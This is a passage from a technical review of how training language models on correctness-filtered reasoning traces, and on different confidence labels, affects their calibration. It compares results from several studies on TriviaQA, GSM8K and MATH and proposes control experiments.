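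The last two rows come close to a test of the filter. Both models trained their confidence on the same responses with the same targets, but only the model in the last row learned its reasoning from correct responses alone. If filtering the reasoning made models overconfident, that model should be worse calibrated, but it had the lower ECE and the higher AUROC. The difference of 0.027 in ECE is small enough that chance may have contributed. The confidence targets could also have overridden any harm from the filter, since they directly train the confidence that the test measures. The comparison counts against the strong claim that learning only from correct reasoning must lead to overconfidence, but it does not cover models trained without confidence targets.

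### What students inherit from their confidence labels

In the experiment with Qwen3-14B's traces on TriviaQA, Xi and colleagues did not filter the training data for correctness, so all of their students trained on wrong answers as well as right ones. The main comparison was between three students trained on the same kind of traces but with different sources for the confidence number at the end. One kept the number the reasoning model had written, another received the share of samples that gave the same answer, and the third received the score of the probe on the reasoning model's hidden state.

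| Source of the confidence label | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on other factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning model's stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.063 | 0.236 |
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.024 | 0.113 |

The second and third students were also trained with extra weight on the confidence tokens, but this explains little of the gap, because the probe's student did nearly as well without the extra weight.

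Each student reproduced the faults of its own labels. On the quarter of traces where the reasoning model's stated confidence most exceeded the probe's score, the student trained on stated confidence ended up 0.59 away from the probe on average, while the probe's student stayed within 0.16. On 13.4% of questions, agreement was far lower than the probe's score and understated the model's accuracy by 0.38, and the student trained on agreement was underconfident there too. The probe's student, like the probe, was confident in the wrong answers that the reasoning model gave every time.

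The first student is the most informative about the cause of the overconfidence. It was trained on the full text of wrong answers and still ended up nearly as overconfident as the reasoning model, because the traces gave high confidence to wrong answers too.

Another student learned from the share of right answers among the samples for each question, information that a correctness filter removes. This share estimated the model's accuracy on the training questions better than the probe did, but the student's ECE was 0.093 on TriviaQA and 0.227 elsewhere, much worse than the probe student's. Xi and colleagues suggest that a student can learn to predict the probe's score from the question because the score depends only on what the hidden state encodes. A success rate also varies for reasons that the hidden state does not reflect, and a student can only memorize that variation for each training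 question.

One test used mixed labels that ranked the traces in the probe's order but took their values from the success rates. ECE on the other questions fell to 0.145, so the order accounts for about 70% of the probe's advantage. Restoring the failure record improves calibration, but less than using a signal available inside the student model.

### Labels that help without a filter to undo

If confidence labels only repaired the harm done by filtering, they should do little for a model that had not been trained on filtered traces. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) started from two ordinary instruct models and did not fine-tune them on filtered traces. They sampled ten traces for each GSM8K training question and used the share of right answers as the confidence label. They then computed the loss only on the confidence tokens, not on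 the reasoning or the answer.

On the GSM8K test, ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 0.193 to 0.055 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The Llama model's AUROC rose from 0.506 to 0.813. On MATH-500, which neither model had trained on, ECE fell from 0.473 to 0.178 for Llama and from 0.379 to 0.259 for Qwen. These gains are at least as large as most of EpiCaR's, although the experiment had no filtering to reverse. The developers had already post-trained both models, which may have harmed their calibration in other ways.

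When Jang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, the Llama model's ECE on GSM8K was roughly 0.11, only about 0.05 higher than with the true labels. Random labels produced about two-thirds of the improvement that true labels did. They cannot have taught the model which questions it would fail, so they presumably made an overconfident model less confident in general. A drop in ECE after training on wrong answers is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from its failures, and a rise in AUROC is better evidence.

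### Switching the filter on and off

The decisive experiment would compare a model trained on filtered traces with one trained on the same traces before filtering. The closest published experiment is in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026). Cacioli fine-tuned the instruct model Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence after short answers to TriviaQA questions. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and set the confidence label by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The model then trained on its most common answer to each question, followed by the label.

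Cacioli's preregistered plan kept only the questions whose most common answer was right. This left 1,107 questions. All ten samples were right for 963 of them, so 87% of the questions had a confidence label of 95%. After the plan failed, Cacioli ran the same training on all 2,000 questions. The table gives the results on new TriviaQA questions.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Answers with near-maximum confidence |
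|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.2% | 0.554 | 97.7% |
| After training with the filter | 49.6% | 0.509 | 98.4% |
| After training without the filter | 49.7% | 0.774 | 49.8% |

The two fine-tuned models were equally accurate, so better answers cannot explain the difference in confidence. The filtered model stayed near maximum confidence while being right half the time. The unfiltered model almost always gave a confidence of 5% or 95%, and was right on 22.3% of the questions where it gave 5% and 77.1% of those where it gave 95%. Shuffling the labels among the questions lowered AUROC to 0.501, which rules out an effect of the answer format alone.

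This is the clearest demonstration that a correctness filter can ruin a confidence signal. With almost no low labels left, the best strategy is to state 95% every time, as in the calculation at the start of this section. But both models were trained on explicit confidence labels, and the filter did its harm by deleting the low ones. Ordinary filtered reasoning traces have no such labels. The answers were also a few words long, with no reasoning, and Cacioli chose the unfiltered version after seeing the filtered one fail, so the result needs to be replicated.

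*Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) compares students trained on filtered and unfiltered reasoning traces from the same teacher, but it does not measure calibration. The filter removed traces in which the teacher revealed that it had seen the true diagnosis, whether or not the answer was right. The student trained on filtered traces corrected itself 0.15 times per response, compared with 0.83 times for the student trained on unfiltered traces and 0.28 times for the teacher. Filtering can evidently change how much a student hesitates, but this filter removed a particular kind of hesitation, in which the teacher argued with the diagnosis it had been shown.

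No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned models on reasoning traces with and without a correctness filter, using no confidence labels, and then measured their calibration on new questions. Such an experiment would need to control for the number of training steps, because the filtered set is smaller and a model trained on every trace would take more steps. Sumit and colleagues handled a similar problem by training one model for two passes over a random half of the answers, which took as many steps as one pass over all of them. Here, the control model could train on a random subset of the unfiltered traces the same size as the filtered set.

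The filter removes wrong answers and also leaves fewer traces of hard questions. A second control would separate these effects by sampling until every question had the same number of correct traces, so that only the wrong answers were missing. If a model trained on these traces were as overconfident as the one trained with the ordinary filter, the missing wrong answers would be the more likely cause. If it were as well calibrated as the unfiltered control, the cause would be the shortage of hard questions, and sampling those questions more often would be the remedy.
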